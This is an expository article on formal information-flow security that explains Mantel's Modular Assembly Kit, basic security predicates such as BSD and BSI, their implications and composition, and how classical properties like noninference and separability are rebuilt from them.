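# Assembling information-flow security properties from basic predicates: Mantel's modular kit, its proof methods and its composition theorems

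## Why keeping a secret is a property of the whole set of possible runs

Information-flow security is the part of computer security that deals with what people can work out from the behaviour they can see. Access control stops someone from opening a file, while information-flow control deals with a program that has legitimately read the file and may reveal part of its contents in its output. Since the early 1980s researchers have proposed many mathematical definitions of a system that keeps its secrets in this sense, and the definitions disagree, sometimes about very simple systems. The Modular Assembly Kit for Security Properties (MAKS), which Heiko Mantel developed between 2000 and 2003, is a framework for breaking such definitions into a few small conditions, proving that a given system meets them, and working out which of them still hold when someone connects two systems.

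Whether a run of a system reveals a secret depends on which other runs were possible, and most of the difficulty comes from this. Making the dependence precise requires a model of systems and their runs.

### Events, traces and systems

An event is an atomic action, such as sending one message. A trace is a finite sequence of events that records one run, or as much of a run as has happened so far. *I-MAKS* (Grewe, Mantel and colleagues, 2018), which rebuilds Mantel's framework in a program that checks proofs, uses ⟨e1.e2.e3⟩ for the trace in which e1, e2 and e3 occur in that order, and ⟨⟩ for the empty trace. The prefixes of ⟨e1.e2⟩ are ⟨⟩, ⟨e1⟩ and ⟨e1.e2⟩. A set of traces is prefix-closed if it contains every prefix of each of its members. A system's set of possible traces should be prefix-closed, because a system that does two things in a row has at some point done only the first.

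The projection of a trace t to a set of events E, written t↾E, is t with every event outside E removed. For example, projecting ⟨e1.e2.e2.e3⟩ to {e1, e2} gives ⟨e1.e2.e2⟩. Projection also represents what a limited observer sees. Someone who can see only the events in a set L sees t↾L during the run t.

*On the Composition of Secure Systems* (Mantel, 2002) defines an event system as a set E of events, a set I of inputs and a set O of outputs within E, and a prefix-closed set Tr of traces over E. Events that are neither inputs nor outputs are internal. The environment controls the inputs, and the system controls all other events. When several events could come next, the system is nondeterministic, and the model records which of them are possible but not how probable each is.

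### Connecting components

Two event systems communicate by sharing events. An output of one may be an input of the other, and no other kind of sharing is allowed. A sequence of events is a run of the whole exactly when its projection to each component is a run of that component:

Tr = { t ∈ (E₁ ∪ E₂)* : t↾E₁ ∈ Tr₁ and t↾E₂ ∈ Tr₂ }

Here (E₁ ∪ E₂)* is the set of all finite sequences of events from E₁ or E₂. The shared events become internal to the composite, while the remaining inputs stay inputs and the remaining outputs stay outputs.

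Suppose a relay has two components. The first accepts a message (*in*), passes it on (*pass*) and reports that it has finished (*done*), so its traces are ⟨in.pass.done⟩ and the prefixes of that trace. The second receives the message (*pass*) and delivers it (*out*), so its traces are ⟨pass.out⟩ and its prefixes. The sequence ⟨in.pass.out.done⟩ is a trace of the composite, because removing *out* leaves a trace of the first component, and keeping only *pass* and *out* leaves a trace of the second. The sequence ⟨in.pass.done.out⟩ is also a trace, because nothing fixes the order of *done* and *out*. But ⟨pass.out⟩ is not a trace of the composite, because its projection to the first component is ⟨pass⟩, and that component cannot pass on a message before it has one. Connecting components restricts what each of them can do. On its own, the second component could receive a message as its first event,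 but inside the relay it has to wait for *in*.

The second component can also refuse an event, since after one *pass* it accepts no other *pass*. A system is total in a set of events if it can never refuse an event of that set, which means that for every possible trace t and every event e in the set, t followed by e is also a possible trace. Much of the earlier literature assumes input totality, which is totality in all inputs, because a sender learns something about the receiver when the receiver refuses its message. Mantel considers this assumption too restrictive to impose on every system and leaves it out of the model.

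Some ways of connecting two components are much kinder to secrets than others, and four of them have names:

- In a *product* the components share no events at all.
- In a *cascade* the first component gets nothing from the second, every output of the first is an input of the second, and the second has no other inputs (I₁ ∩ O₂ = ∅ and O₁ = I₂).
- A *relaxed cascade* keeps only the ban on traffic backwards (I₁ ∩ O₂ = ∅). The relay is one of these, since *done* leaves the first component without entering the second.
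- *Feedback* is communication both ways.

In *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets Closed Under Selective Interleaving*, McLean (1994) describes feedback using a front end and a back end. A user gives the front end an input, and the front end's output goes to the back end. The back end's reply returns to the front end as another input before the user gets an answer. McLean shows that product and feedback are enough to build the general connection, in which each component can communicate with the other and with the outside world.

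### Noninterference, and what nondeterminism does to it

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, gave the definition from which the others descend. Their system is a deterministic state machine. It has users, commands, and states with one initial state among them; one function gives the next state for each state, user and command, and another gives what each user sees in each state. Take a sequence w of commands, each labelled with the user who issued it, and a group of users G. To purge w of G is to delete every command that a member of G issued. Write out(w, u) for what user u sees after the machine has worked through w from its initial state. The group G does not interfere with a group G′ exactly when

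out(w, u) = out(purge_G(w), u)

for every sequence w and every user u in G′. Whatever the members of G did, the others see what they would have seen had G done nothing. One can purge a set of commands in the same way. If the commands that create, write, modify and delete a certain file do not interfere with u, and the file did not exist at the start, then the machine goes on reporting to u that there is no such file, whatever anyone has since done with it.

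Later work mostly reduces the users to two levels. High-level events belong to the side with the secrets, and low-level events are those the observer sees. Noninterference requires that deleting the high-level inputs leave the low-level outputs unchanged.

The equation makes sense only because each side has a single value. Specifications of concurrent or distributed systems rarely give them single values, because they usually leave open which component moves first. For example, a system may answer each low-level query with either 0 or 1 without ever consulting a secret. Two runs with the same low-level inputs can then produce different outputs although nothing has leaked, so a definition that requires identical outputs would reject the system. Earlier choices can also affect later answers. McLean (1990, in *Security Models and Information Flow*) considers a system that may answer a low-level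 input *a* with *x* or *y*, and can answer a later input *b* with *c* only if it earlier answered *x*. The possible answers to *b* therefore depend on the system's earlier choice as well as on the input history.

An obvious repair is to compare the outputs that are possible with the secret activity and without it. Researchers took roughly this approach, but their definitions differ. A definition can compare a run only with its purged version, or with every other version of the secret inputs. It can require the high-level outputs to stay the same when the inputs change, or it can let them change and specify at which points in the run.

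### The runs that fit an observation

What these definitions have in common is a picture of the observer. In the worst case she knows exactly how the system works, that is, she knows Tr. During a run she sees some sequence ν of low-level events. She can then form the set of all runs that would have looked the same to her:

{ t ∈ Tr : t↾L = ν }

Zakinthinos and Lee (1997), in *A General Theory of Security Properties*, call this the low-level equivalent set. It includes the run that took place, but she cannot tell which one that is. If every run in the set contains a certain secret event, she knows that it happened, and if none does, she knows that it did not. The secret is safe when the set is varied enough, so Zakinthinos and Lee define a security property as a condition that every such set must meet. Such properties are called possibilistic because they concern which runs are possible and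 ignore how probable they are.

The table shows how delicate this property is, using a toy system with a secret event h and a visible event l. The only requirement is that no observation ever proves that h occurred. Each row adds one trace to the row above it.

| Possible traces | Observation that proves h | Secure? |
|---|---|---|
| ⟨⟩, ⟨h⟩ | none | yes |
| ⟨⟩, ⟨h⟩, ⟨h.l⟩ | ⟨l⟩ | no |
| ⟨⟩, ⟨h⟩, ⟨h.l⟩, ⟨l⟩ | none | yes |
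| ⟨⟩, ⟨h⟩, ⟨h.l⟩, ⟨l⟩, ⟨h.l.l⟩ | ⟨l.l⟩ | no |

In the second system, l can happen only after h, so an observer who sees l knows that h has happened. The third system adds the run in which l happens by itself, so seeing l no longer reveals whether h happened. Adding one more run makes the system leak again, because it introduces a new observation, ⟨l.l⟩, which only a run containing h can produce. The trace ⟨h.l⟩ is a leak in the second system but harmless in the third, so we can't tell whether a trace is safe by inspecting it alone.

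Adding ⟨l.l⟩ would fix the fourth system. Possibilistic security properties are closure properties in the sense of Grewe and colleagues, which means that one can always enlarge a set of traces to one that has the property. If the set contains a given run, it must also contain certain others. Enlarging the set is not a method for building secure systems, because the larger system may do things its designer never wanted.

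Read from the bottom up, the table shows a risk for programmers, who commonly start from a loose specification and remove choices until a single program is left. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives the example of a system that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. The system's possible outputs do not depend on the bit, but one permitted implementation always outputs the bit.

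### Why the theories of safety and liveness do not apply

In Alpern and Schneider's 1985 framework, a property is a set of acceptable traces, and a system has the property if all its traces are in that set. Every such property is the intersection of a safety property, which rules out bad things, and a liveness property, which requires good things to happen eventually. Abadi and Lamport had a composition principle for such properties, which lets one use the components' specifications to determine whether the composite system meets its own. By McLean's account, several security researchers were trying to apply this principle to confidentiality in the early 1990s.

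He argues that it cannot be used directly as follows. Let P be the requirement that every low-level behaviour is compatible with every high-level behaviour, and suppose that P were a set of acceptable traces. The system that can do anything satisfies P, so every trace would be acceptable and every system would satisfy P. But a system that repeats each high-level input as a low-level output one step later does not satisfy P, so P cannot be a set of acceptable traces. Zakinthinos and Lee prove the same for security properties in general by deleting a trace that the property requires.

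McLean separates the warning that a secure specification can have a leaky implementation from the more basic fact that P is not definable in the Alpern-Schneider framework. Because of this fact, a composition principle for that framework does not apply to P, even if nobody ever refines anything. Some properties that are not properties of single traces can still be approximated by a condition on single traces. For example, the average response time within one long run is a fair substitute for the average over all runs. For secrets, McLean mentions a proposal based on Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that produces a given sequence), under which a trace is secure if its low-level part is no help in finding its high-level inputs. He objects that this gives up the simplicity for which people use possibilistic models. His objection seems right, and the field went on to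 work with sets of traces directly. In 2008 Clarkson and Schneider introduced the name hyperproperty for any property of this type, a set of sets of traces.

### Rival definitions, 1982 to 2000

Because there was no general theory, people proposed definitions one at a time. Here are the best-known definitions proposed by 2000, each summarized in one line.

| Year | Definition | Proposed by | Idea |
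|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Noninterference | Goguen and Meseguer | Deleting high-level commands changes nothing the low level sees |
| 1986 | Nondeducibility | Sutherland | No low-level observation rules out a possible sequence of high-level inputs |
| 1987 | Generalized noninterference | McCullough | After any change to the high-level inputs, a change to the high-level outputs restores a possible run |
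| 1987 | Restrictiveness | McCullough | A stronger condition that survives composition |
| 1988 | Forward correctability | Johnson and Thayer | Limits where in a run such repairs may come, and survives composition |
| 1988 | Nondeducibility on outputs | Guttman and Nadel | Protects high-level outputs as well as inputs |
| 1990 | Noninference | O'Halloran | Striking out all high-level events leaves a possible run |
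| 1994 | Separability | McLean | Any high-level history goes with any low-level history, in any interleaving |
| 1994 | Generalized noninference | McLean | Some run without high-level inputs always looks the same |
| 1997 | Perfect security property | Zakinthinos and Lee | Like separability, but low-level events may influence high-level ones |

Some of this variety reflects differences in what people need. Noninterference protects only high-level inputs, so it has nothing to protect in a program that turns a public seed into a secret cryptographic key, as McLean pointed out in 1990. The program could publish the key without violating the definition. Separability, by contrast, is too strict. It rejects a system that only copies low-level events into a confidential audit log, because the log entries depend on those events, even though nothing secret reaches the low level.

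Composition was the other source of new definitions. McCullough showed in 1987 that two systems can each satisfy generalized noninterference while their composition does not, so he replaced it with restrictiveness. By the end of the 1990s there were a number of composition results, some for arbitrary connections and some only for cascades, each with its own style of proof. Mantel describes them as only loosely connected.

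McLean's 1994 paper was the first serious attempt to organize information-flow properties. His selective interleaving functions take two runs and build a third by copying prescribed events from each, and a security property requires that this third run is always possible. This allowed him to prove composition results for whole classes of properties at once. But his framework cannot express forward correctability, and Zakinthinos and Lee argued that it cannot express their perfect security property either. Their framework of low-level equivalent sets is more expressive. In *The Framework of Selective Interleaving Functions and the Modular Assembly Kit*, however, Mantel (2005) observes that most frameworks after McLean's lost the ability to derive composition results for a whole class. He says he built the kit mainly to combine this ability with greater expressiveness.

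In *Possibilistic Definitions of Security*, Mantel (2000) proposed expressing each security definition as a conjunction of basic security predicates. Each predicate is a closure condition on the set of possible traces that blocks one kind of deduction, such as the deduction that a confidential event has occurred. His doctoral thesis, *A uniform framework for the formal specification and verification of information flow* (Mantel, 2003), also separates the part of a security requirement that depends on the application, such as which events are confidential and for whom, from the part that does not. Only the application-independent part is assembled from the basic predicates, and a proof about one predicate can be reused for every definition that contains it.

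## The building blocks: views and basic security predicates

Grewe and colleagues write a security requirement in Mantel's kit as a pair of a set of views and a set of basic security predicates (BSPs). A view sorts the events of a system for one observer, specifying which are secret from that observer. A BSP is a condition on the set of possible traces Tr that takes a view as a parameter and specifies what the observer must be unable to work out about the secret events. The system meets the requirement when every predicate holds for every view. If a company later decides that some event is confidential after all, its engineers edit a view and keep the predicates.

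### Flow policies and views

A view usually comes from a flow policy. In Mantel's definition, a flow policy has a set of security domains, which may be groups of users, collections of files or regions of memory. It puts every ordered pair of domains into exactly one of three relations:

- d₁ →V d₂ means that d₂ can see the events of d₁.
- d₁ ↛ d₂ means that d₂ cannot see the events of d₁ and must not be able to deduce anything about them.
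- d₁ →N d₂ means that d₂ cannot see the events of d₁, but nobody minds if d₂ deduces them.

Every domain sees its own events, so d →V d always holds. To apply the policy to a particular system, one assigns a domain dom(e) to each event e. The view of a domain d is then the triple (V, N, C) with

V = { e ∈ E : dom(e) →V d }
N = { e ∈ E : dom(e) →N d }
C = { e ∈ E : dom(e) ↛ d }

Each event of the system belongs to exactly one of the three sets. The events in V are visible to d, those in C are confidential, and those in N are don't-care events.

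With only a low-level domain L and a high-level domain H, and H ↛ L, the low-level observer's view is (L, ∅, H). Some definitions protect only the high-level inputs HI. For these, one splits the high-level domain into HI and H∖HI and makes H∖HI don't-care for L, which gives the view (L, H∖HI, HI). The high-level domains have views too, but nothing is confidential for them, so C is empty and every BSP holds trivially. Mantel considers only policies in which →V is transitive, which excludes those that let a secret reach an observer through a trusted intermediary but not directly.

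The sets V, N and C need not follow the division into inputs, outputs and internal events. Mantel (2000), in *Unwinding Possibilistic Security Properties*, notes that an adversary may observe internal events with some effort. He therefore gives the system a separate interface for security purposes, which can contain more than the inputs and outputs of ordinary use.

The third class is useful because a system can be secure if we classify an event as don't-care, but insecure if we classify it as visible or confidential. Suppose a server sends a visible reply *l* after either a secret request *h* or an internal timer event *n*, so that its longest traces are ⟨h.l⟩ and ⟨n.l⟩. If n is a don't-care event, an observer who sees l learns nothing about h, because the timer could have triggered the reply. If n is visible, a reply without a timer event reveals that there was a request. If n is confidential,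 every reply reveals that some confidential event has occurred, because the server never replies without one. Mantel (2001), in *Preserving Information Flow Properties under Refinement*, makes the general point that replacing the don't-care relation with either of the others makes a policy more restrictive.

A don't-care event differs from a public one in that the observer cannot see it. The timer protects h only as long as it stays hidden from her, so an event she might see belongs in V even if nobody minds her seeing it.

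### Perturbing a trace and repairing it

The version of the kit in Mantel's 2003 thesis has fourteen BSPs, all with the same pattern. Each BSP takes a possible trace τ and changes its confidential events in a prescribed way, which gives a sequence t that may not be a possible trace. The BSP holds if t can always be repaired into a possible trace τ′ by adding or removing don't-care events. The visible events stay the same throughout, so τ′ is an alternative explanation of what the observer saw.

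Mantel calls the change to the confidential events the perturbation and the repair the correction. There are four perturbations:

- *Removal* (R) deletes all confidential events at once.
- *Deletion* (D) deletes only the last confidential event.
- *Insertion* (I) adds one confidential event somewhere after the last one.
- *Insertion of admissible events* (IA) does the same, but only where the new event could plausibly have occurred.

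The predicates differ in how much of the trace a correction may change. A predicate with no prefix allows changes to don't-care events anywhere in the trace. The prefix S, for strict, allows none. The prefix BS, for backwards-strict, allows them only after the perturbation. The prefix FC, for forward-correctable, applies to perturbations directly before a visible event and restricts what may change between the perturbation and that event.

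| | Free | Strict | Backwards-strict | Forward-correctable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | R | SR | | |
| Deletion | D | SD | BSD | FCD |
| Insertion | I | SI | BSI | FCI |
| Admissible insertion | IA | SIA | BSIA | FCIA |

Two cells are empty because removal can alter a trace in many places, which leaves no single point after which to confine the repairs.

The definitions share some notation. The letters α and β stand for sequences of events and c for a confidential event. In all the predicates except R and SR, α contains no confidential events (α↾C = ⟨⟩). Write α′ ≈ α if α′ has the same visible events as α in the same order and also has no confidential events:

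α′ ≈ α means α′↾V = α↾V and α′↾C = ⟨⟩

So α′ can differ from α only in its don't-care events.

### Deleting secret events

Removal deals with all the confidential events of a trace at once:

**R:** for every τ ∈ Tr there is a τ′ ∈ Tr with τ′↾C = ⟨⟩ and τ′↾V = τ↾V.

Whatever the observer sees, some run without any confidential events would have looked the same. She can therefore never be sure that anything confidential has happened. Backwards-strict deletion works on one event at a time:

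**BSD:** if β.c.α ∈ Tr, then β.α′ ∈ Tr for some α′ ≈ α.

Because α has no confidential events, c is the last confidential event in the trace. BSD requires that the system could have done β, skipped c, and still produced the visible events of α. Mantel interprets this to mean that c must not enable any observation that was impossible without it.

BSD deletes the last confidential event in a trace. The previous confidential event is then the last one, so BSD can be applied again until none remains, and BSD therefore implies R. But R does not imply BSD, or even D. A system with the traces ⟨⟩, ⟨h⟩, ⟨h.h⟩, ⟨h.h.l⟩ and ⟨l⟩ is a counterexample. It satisfies R because ⟨l⟩ is possible without any h. Deleting only the last h from ⟨h.h.l⟩ gives ⟨h.l⟩, which is impossible, and there are no don't-care events that could repair the trace. An observer who sees l cannot tell whether h has occurred, but knows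 that it has not occurred exactly once.

The predicate D relaxes BSD by also allowing repairs before the deleted event. Any β′ with the same visible and confidential events as β may replace it. Suppose a system's traces are the prefixes of ⟨v.h.l⟩ and ⟨n.v.l⟩, where v and l are visible, h is confidential and n is don't-care. This system satisfies D but not BSD, because it can show v and l without the secret h only if the internal preparation n comes first.

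Deleting h from ⟨v.h.l⟩ gives ⟨v.l⟩, which is not a possible trace. Adding n at the front gives a possible trace, so D holds. BSD fails because it requires the beginning ⟨v⟩ to stay unchanged, and the system cannot get from ⟨v⟩ to l without h.

An observer who sees v and then l cannot tell which run took place, so the secret is safe by the low-level equivalent set test. BSD is stricter because it does not let the secret event make a new observation possible once v has occurred without the preparation. The alternative explanation for that observation requires a different past, in which the preparation did occur. Grewe and colleagues say that allowing repairs at arbitrary points can be too liberal for some systems and miss intuitively insecure behaviour. D seems a defensible choice for a single system with a passive observer. The case for BSD is stronger when the system is a component of a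 larger one, because another component may already have reacted to the past that D allows a repair to change.

The server with the timer satisfies BSD but not strict deletion (SD). Its traces are the prefixes of ⟨h.l⟩ and ⟨n.l⟩. Deleting h from ⟨h.l⟩ gives ⟨l⟩, which is not a possible trace, so SD fails. BSD allows a change after the deletion point, and inserting n there gives the possible trace ⟨n.l⟩. Deleting h from ⟨h⟩ gives the empty trace, which is already possible, so BSD holds.

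### Inserting secret events

A system can keep people from learning that a confidential event happened and still let them learn that it did not. Suppose the only traces are ⟨⟩, ⟨h⟩ and ⟨l⟩, with h confidential and l visible, so the system does one of the two and stops. R and BSD both hold, because the only trace that contains h is ⟨h⟩, and deleting h leaves the empty trace. But anyone who sees l knows that h has not happened. This can matter as much as learning that h has happened. For example, the fact that a patient has not had a certain treatment is confidential.

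Backwards-strict insertion blocks this deduction:

**BSI:** if β.α ∈ Tr, then for every c ∈ C, β.c.α′ ∈ Tr for some α′ ≈ α.

In the example, take β = ⟨⟩ and α = ⟨l⟩. Since there are no don't-care events, BSI requires ⟨h.l⟩ to be possible. It is not, so BSI fails.

BSI is a strong condition. If α is empty, it requires β.c to be possible after every possible trace β, so the system must be total in C, meaning that it can never refuse a confidential event. No system with finitely many traces can satisfy this unless C is empty. The condition may be reasonable for confidential inputs, since the user decides when to send them, but it seems wrong for confidential events that the system itself produces. BSI can fail even when no events are visible. For example, if V = ∅ and the only traces are ⟨⟩ and ⟨h⟩, it fails because ⟨h.h⟩ is impossible. A person who knows Tr can deduce that h never occurs twice,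 but she can do so without watching the system.

The admissibility condition avoids this result. It depends on a parameter ρ, a function that picks out a set of events ρ(V, N, C) for each view. A confidential event c is ρ-admissible after β if there is some sequence γ such that

γ.c ∈ Tr and γ↾ρ(V, N, C) = β↾ρ(V, N, C)

That is, c can occur after some history that agrees with β on the events ρ has picked out. The predicate then considers only such events:

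**BSIA:** if β.α ∈ Tr and c is ρ-admissible after β, then β.c.α′ ∈ Tr for some α′ ≈ α.

ρ determines which earlier events may legitimately affect whether c can occur. If ρ picks out all events, γ must equal β, and BSIA applies only where β.c is already possible. If ρ picks out only the confidential events, c must be insertable after β whenever it can follow some run with the same sequence of confidential events, whatever visible events that run contained. If ρ picks out nothing, c must be insertable everywhere as soon as it is possible anywhere. A larger ρ makes fewer events admissible and so weakens the predicate.

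The choice of ρ matters for the confidential audit log that separability rejects. Let l be a visible action and h the log entry that records it, so that the traces are ⟨⟩, ⟨l⟩ and ⟨l.h⟩. If ρ picks out all events, BSIA holds, because h is admissible only after ⟨l⟩, where it can occur. If ρ picks out only C, the empty trace and ⟨l⟩ have the same confidential history, so h is also admissible at the start. BSIA then requires ⟨h.l⟩ to be a possible trace, which it is not, so BSIA fails. BSI fails for the same reason. Mantel introduced the admissibility condition for cases like this, where high-level events depend harmlessly on low-level ones. His original version required β.c ∈ Tr, which is the case where ρ picks out every event.

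### Two dimensions of secrecy

The relation between deletion and insertion is easier to see if one looks at what can happen next. Let Obs(β) be the set of visible sequences that can follow β when no further confidential event occurs:

Obs(β) = { α↾V : β.α ∈ Tr and α↾C = ⟨⟩ }

BSD is equivalent to

Obs(β.c) ⊆ Obs(β)

for every β and every confidential c, and BSI is equivalent to the opposite inclusion,

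Obs(β) ⊆ Obs(β.c)

BSIA requires that opposite inclusion only where c is admissible. So a deletion predicate ensures that a secret event makes no new observations possible, and an insertion predicate ensures that it makes none impossible. Mantel describes these as two dimensions of possibilistic security. An observation that is possible only if a secret event has occurred proves that it has, and an observation that the event would make impossible proves that it has not.

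If a system satisfies BSD, and satisfies BSIA with all events in ρ, then Obs(β.c) = Obs(β) whenever the secret event c can occur after β, so c does not change which observations are possible next.

Neither dimension can replace the other, even with the strictest limits on corrections. The system with the traces ⟨⟩, ⟨h⟩ and ⟨l⟩ satisfies SD, the strongest deletion predicate, but fails IA even when ρ picks out all events, which makes IA the weakest of the free, strict and backwards-strict insertion requirements. Conversely, the system whose traces are the empty sequence and all sequences of h and l that begin with h satisfies SI but fails R. SI holds because inserting an h after any existing ones always gives a possible trace. R fails because ⟨h.l⟩ is possible but no trace without h contains l. An observer who sees l therefore knows that h has happened, but can never tell how often.

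Deletion and insertion together make it possible to construct any secret history that the insertion predicate permits. The construction deletes the confidential events one at a time, starting with the last, and then inserts others from front to back, with a repair after each step if needed. The visible events never change. Predicates about a single event can therefore yield guarantees about whole sequences of events.

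### Changes directly before a visible event

BSD allows the system to insert don't-care events between the place where c was and the next visible event. Sometimes that is too generous. If the next visible event is an input from a user, for example, one may want the system to accept it at once, with or without c. Mantel added FCD and FCI in 2002 to express such conditions. They take a parameter Γ that consists of three sets of events:

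- Υ contains the confidential events to delete or insert.
- ∇ contains the visible events in front of which this happens.
- Δ contains the don't-care events that a repair may use before that visible event.

Let c be in C ∩ Υ and v in V ∩ ∇.

**FCD:** if β.c.v.α ∈ Tr, then β.δ.v.α′ ∈ Tr for some α′ ≈ α and some sequence δ of events from N ∩ Δ.

**FCI:** if β.v.α ∈ Tr, then β.c.δ.v.α′ ∈ Tr for some α′ ≈ α and some sequence δ of events from N ∩ Δ.

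Both predicates allow only events from Δ between the perturbation and v, so if Δ is empty, v must be possible immediately after the perturbation. After v, they allow the usual backwards-strict repairs.

For the server with the timer, let Υ = {h} and ∇ = {l}. If Δ = {n}, FCD holds, because n can occur in place of the deleted h before the server sends l. If Δ is empty, FCD fails, because after h is deleted the server would have to send l immediately, which it cannot do. BSD holds in both cases, so BSD does not imply FCD.

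FCD does not imply BSD either. In a system whose only complete run is ⟨h.n.l⟩, h never occurs directly before l, so FCD holds vacuously. BSD fails because l is impossible without h. The forward-correctable predicates restrict the repairs more than the backwards-strict ones do but apply to fewer traces, so they are used together with BSD and BSI, as in forward correctability, from which they take their name.

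The other eight predicates use the same ideas. In the table, β′ is any sequence with β′↾(V ∪ C) = β↾(V ∪ C), so it differs from β only in don't-care events. Wherever α occurs, it contains no confidential events, and α′ ≈ α.

| Predicate | If this holds | then this must hold |
|---|---|---|
| SR | τ ∈ Tr | τ↾(V ∪ N) ∈ Tr |
| D | β.c.α ∈ Tr | β′.α′ ∈ Tr for some β′ and α′ |
| SD | β.c.α ∈ Tr | β.α ∈ Tr |
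| I | β.α ∈ Tr | β′.c.α′ ∈ Tr for some β′ and α′ |
| SI | β.α ∈ Tr | β.c.α ∈ Tr |
| IA | β.α ∈ Tr and c is ρ-admissible after β | β′.c.α′ ∈ Tr for some β′ and α′ |
| SIA | β.α ∈ Tr and c is ρ-admissible after β | β.c.α ∈ Tr |
| FCIA | β.v.α ∈ Tr and c is ρ-admissible after β | β.c.δ.v.α′ ∈ Tr for some δ and α′, as in FCI |

### Which predicates imply which

Allowing fewer repairs makes a predicate stronger, and so does inserting more events. Most of the implications follow from this. For a fixed view, ρ and Γ they are:

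- SD ⇒ BSD ⇒ D ⇒ R, and also SD ⇒ SR ⇒ R
- SI ⇒ BSI ⇒ I
- SIA ⇒ BSIA ⇒ IA
- SI ⇒ SIA, BSI ⇒ BSIA, I ⇒ IA and FCI ⇒ FCIA
- SD ⇒ FCD, SI ⇒ FCI and SIA ⇒ FCIA

Bračevac, Gay and colleagues prove all of these with the proof assistant Isabelle in *An Isabelle/HOL Formalization of the Modular Assembly Kit for Security Properties*. They also prove that, when Δ contains every don't-care event, BSD implies FCD, BSI implies FCI, and BSIA implies FCIA. Mantel's 2002 paper gives a partial converse to the implication from BSI to BSIA, namely that BSI is equivalent to BSIA together with totality in C. Totality means that the system can never refuse a confidential event, so every such event is admissible everywhere and the extra premise of BSIA excludes nothing.

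One can also keep the predicate and change the view. Moving a visible event from V to N preserves R, D, BSD and the insertion predicates I and BSI, because the observer sees less and the system has more events available for repairs. The move also preserves IA, SIA and BSIA, provided the set that ρ picks out does not shrink.

Changing a confidential event to don't-care preserves R, D and BSD, as one would expect, since there is less to protect, but it can violate BSI. Suppose a system's traces are all sequences of h₁, h₂ and l in which l occurs only if the first event was h₂. While both h₁ and h₂ are confidential, BSI holds, because it only covers insertions after the last confidential event, and these leave the first event unchanged. If h₂ becomes don't-care, ⟨h₂.l⟩ no longer contains a confidential event, so BSI also covers inserting h₁ at the front. No trace that begins with h₁ contains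 l, so BSI fails. Anyone who sees l can deduce that h₁ did not come first, which BSI did not rule out while h₂ was confidential.

Mantel's theorem on changes of view handles this by also assuming that BSD holds for the original view. BSI then still holds after events are moved from C to N, because one can delete h₂ before inserting h₁. In the example BSD fails, since l cannot occur without h₂. So his remark that don't-care is the less restrictive classification is right for deletion predicates, and for insertion predicates when BSD also holds, but not for BSI alone.

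The strict predicates are not needed as separate predicates, because others can express them under a changed view. Bračevac and colleagues prove that SD for the view (V, N, C) is the same condition as BSD for (V ∪ N, ∅, C). The second view makes every don't-care event visible, so no event is left for repairs. In the same way, SR reduces to R and SI to BSI, and SIA reduces to BSIA if ρ selects the same events for both views. When a view has no don't-care events, the free, strict and backwards-strict versions of each perturbation coincide.

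### How basic are the basic predicates?

The formal definition of a basic security predicate (BSP) does not require it to be simple or independent of other BSPs, although the name suggests both. Grewe and colleagues define a BSP as a function that assigns a closure property to each view. A closure property is one that any set of traces can be made to satisfy by adding traces. The set of all sequences of events contains every set of traces Tr, so any condition that this largest set satisfies is a closure property in their sense.

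Many conditions pass this test. "The system can never refuse a visible event" is one, though it is unrelated to secrecy. "Tr is infinite" is another, provided that there is at least one event. The conjunction of BSD and BSI also passes, because the largest set satisfies both. Under the formal definition, a property assembled from several BSPs for one view is therefore itself a BSP, so the definition does not distinguish basic predicates from the properties built from them. All fourteen predicates follow the pattern of perturbation and correction, but that pattern is not part of the definition that the proof assistant checks.

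The fourteen predicates are not minimal. Four of them can be expressed as other predicates by changing the view, and BSI can be split into BSIA and totality in C, which are both conditions of the permitted kind. BSI would therefore not count as basic if the term meant that a predicate could not be split further.

Mantel left the list of predicates open. *Possibilistic Definitions of Security* offers a general schema for adding new ones, and he added FCD and FCI himself when he needed them. In the talk *Characteristics of Basic Security Predicates*, Tasch reported that the classical predicates are not always enough in practice and that various extensions exist, but that no criteria determine when an information-flow property counts as a BSP. He proposed some characteristics to fill this gap.

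A practical criterion might serve better than a purely logical one, because building blocks are meant to let someone prove theorems about them once and reuse those theorems for every property that contains them. All fourteen predicates have a theorem that reduces them to conditions on single steps. In the formalization, eleven also have a theorem about connected components. The other three, D, I and IA, allow repairs to the past.

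## Known security properties rebuilt from the predicates

To rebuild a known security property in Mantel's kit, one chooses views and a few predicates that must all hold for them. The best-known properties need only the view of the low-level observer, in one of two versions:

- The *all-high view* (L, ∅, H) makes every high-level event confidential.
- The *high-input view* (L, H∖HI, HI) makes only the high-level inputs confidential and the other high-level events don't-care.

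Mantel states most of the following correspondences in one theorem. The interleaving-based version of generalized noninterference comes from the library of Bračevac and colleagues, which follows Mantel's thesis.

| Property | Original idea | View | BSPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noninference | Striking out all high-level events of a possible run leaves a possible run. | all-high | R |
| Generalized noninference | Every observation has an explanation without high-level inputs. | high-input | R |
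| Generalized noninterference | If the high-level inputs change, later changes to other high-level events can restore a possible run. | high-input | BSD, BSI |
| Interleaving-based generalized noninterference | Every observation fits every sequence of high-level inputs, in every interleaving. | high-input | D, I |
| Forward correctability | In addition to generalized noninterference, a change directly before a low-level input needs no repair until after that input. | high-input | BSD, BSI, FCD, FCI |
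| Nondeducibility on outputs | Every observation fits every high-level behaviour that is possible with the same low-level user inputs. | all-high | BSD, BSIA with ρ = C ∪ (V ∩ UI) |
| Separability | Every observation fits every possible high-level behaviour, in every interleaving. | all-high | BSD, BSIA with ρ = C |
| Perfect security property | High-level events may depend on low-level ones, but not the other way round. | all-high | BSD, BSIA with ρ = V ∪ N ∪ C |

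UI is the set of user inputs. For forward correctability, ∇ and Υ contain all inputs and Δ is empty, so FCD and FCI allow no repair between the changed high-level input and the low-level input that follows it.

### Two of the equivalences

Noninference requires that τ↾L ∈ Tr for every τ ∈ Tr. For the all-high view, R requires that for every τ ∈ Tr there is a τ′ ∈ Tr with τ′↾H = ⟨⟩ and τ′↾L = τ↾L. These are the same condition:

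- Suppose noninference holds, and let τ′ = τ↾L. This is a possible trace without high-level events, and it has the same low-level events as τ, so R holds.
- Suppose R holds. Since τ′ has no high-level events and every event is in L or H, τ′ = τ′↾L = τ↾L. Since τ′ is a possible trace, so is τ↾L.

The second step works only because there are no don't-care events. In the high-input view, τ′ may contain high-level outputs and internal events, so it can differ from τ↾L. This is the only difference between noninference and generalized noninference.

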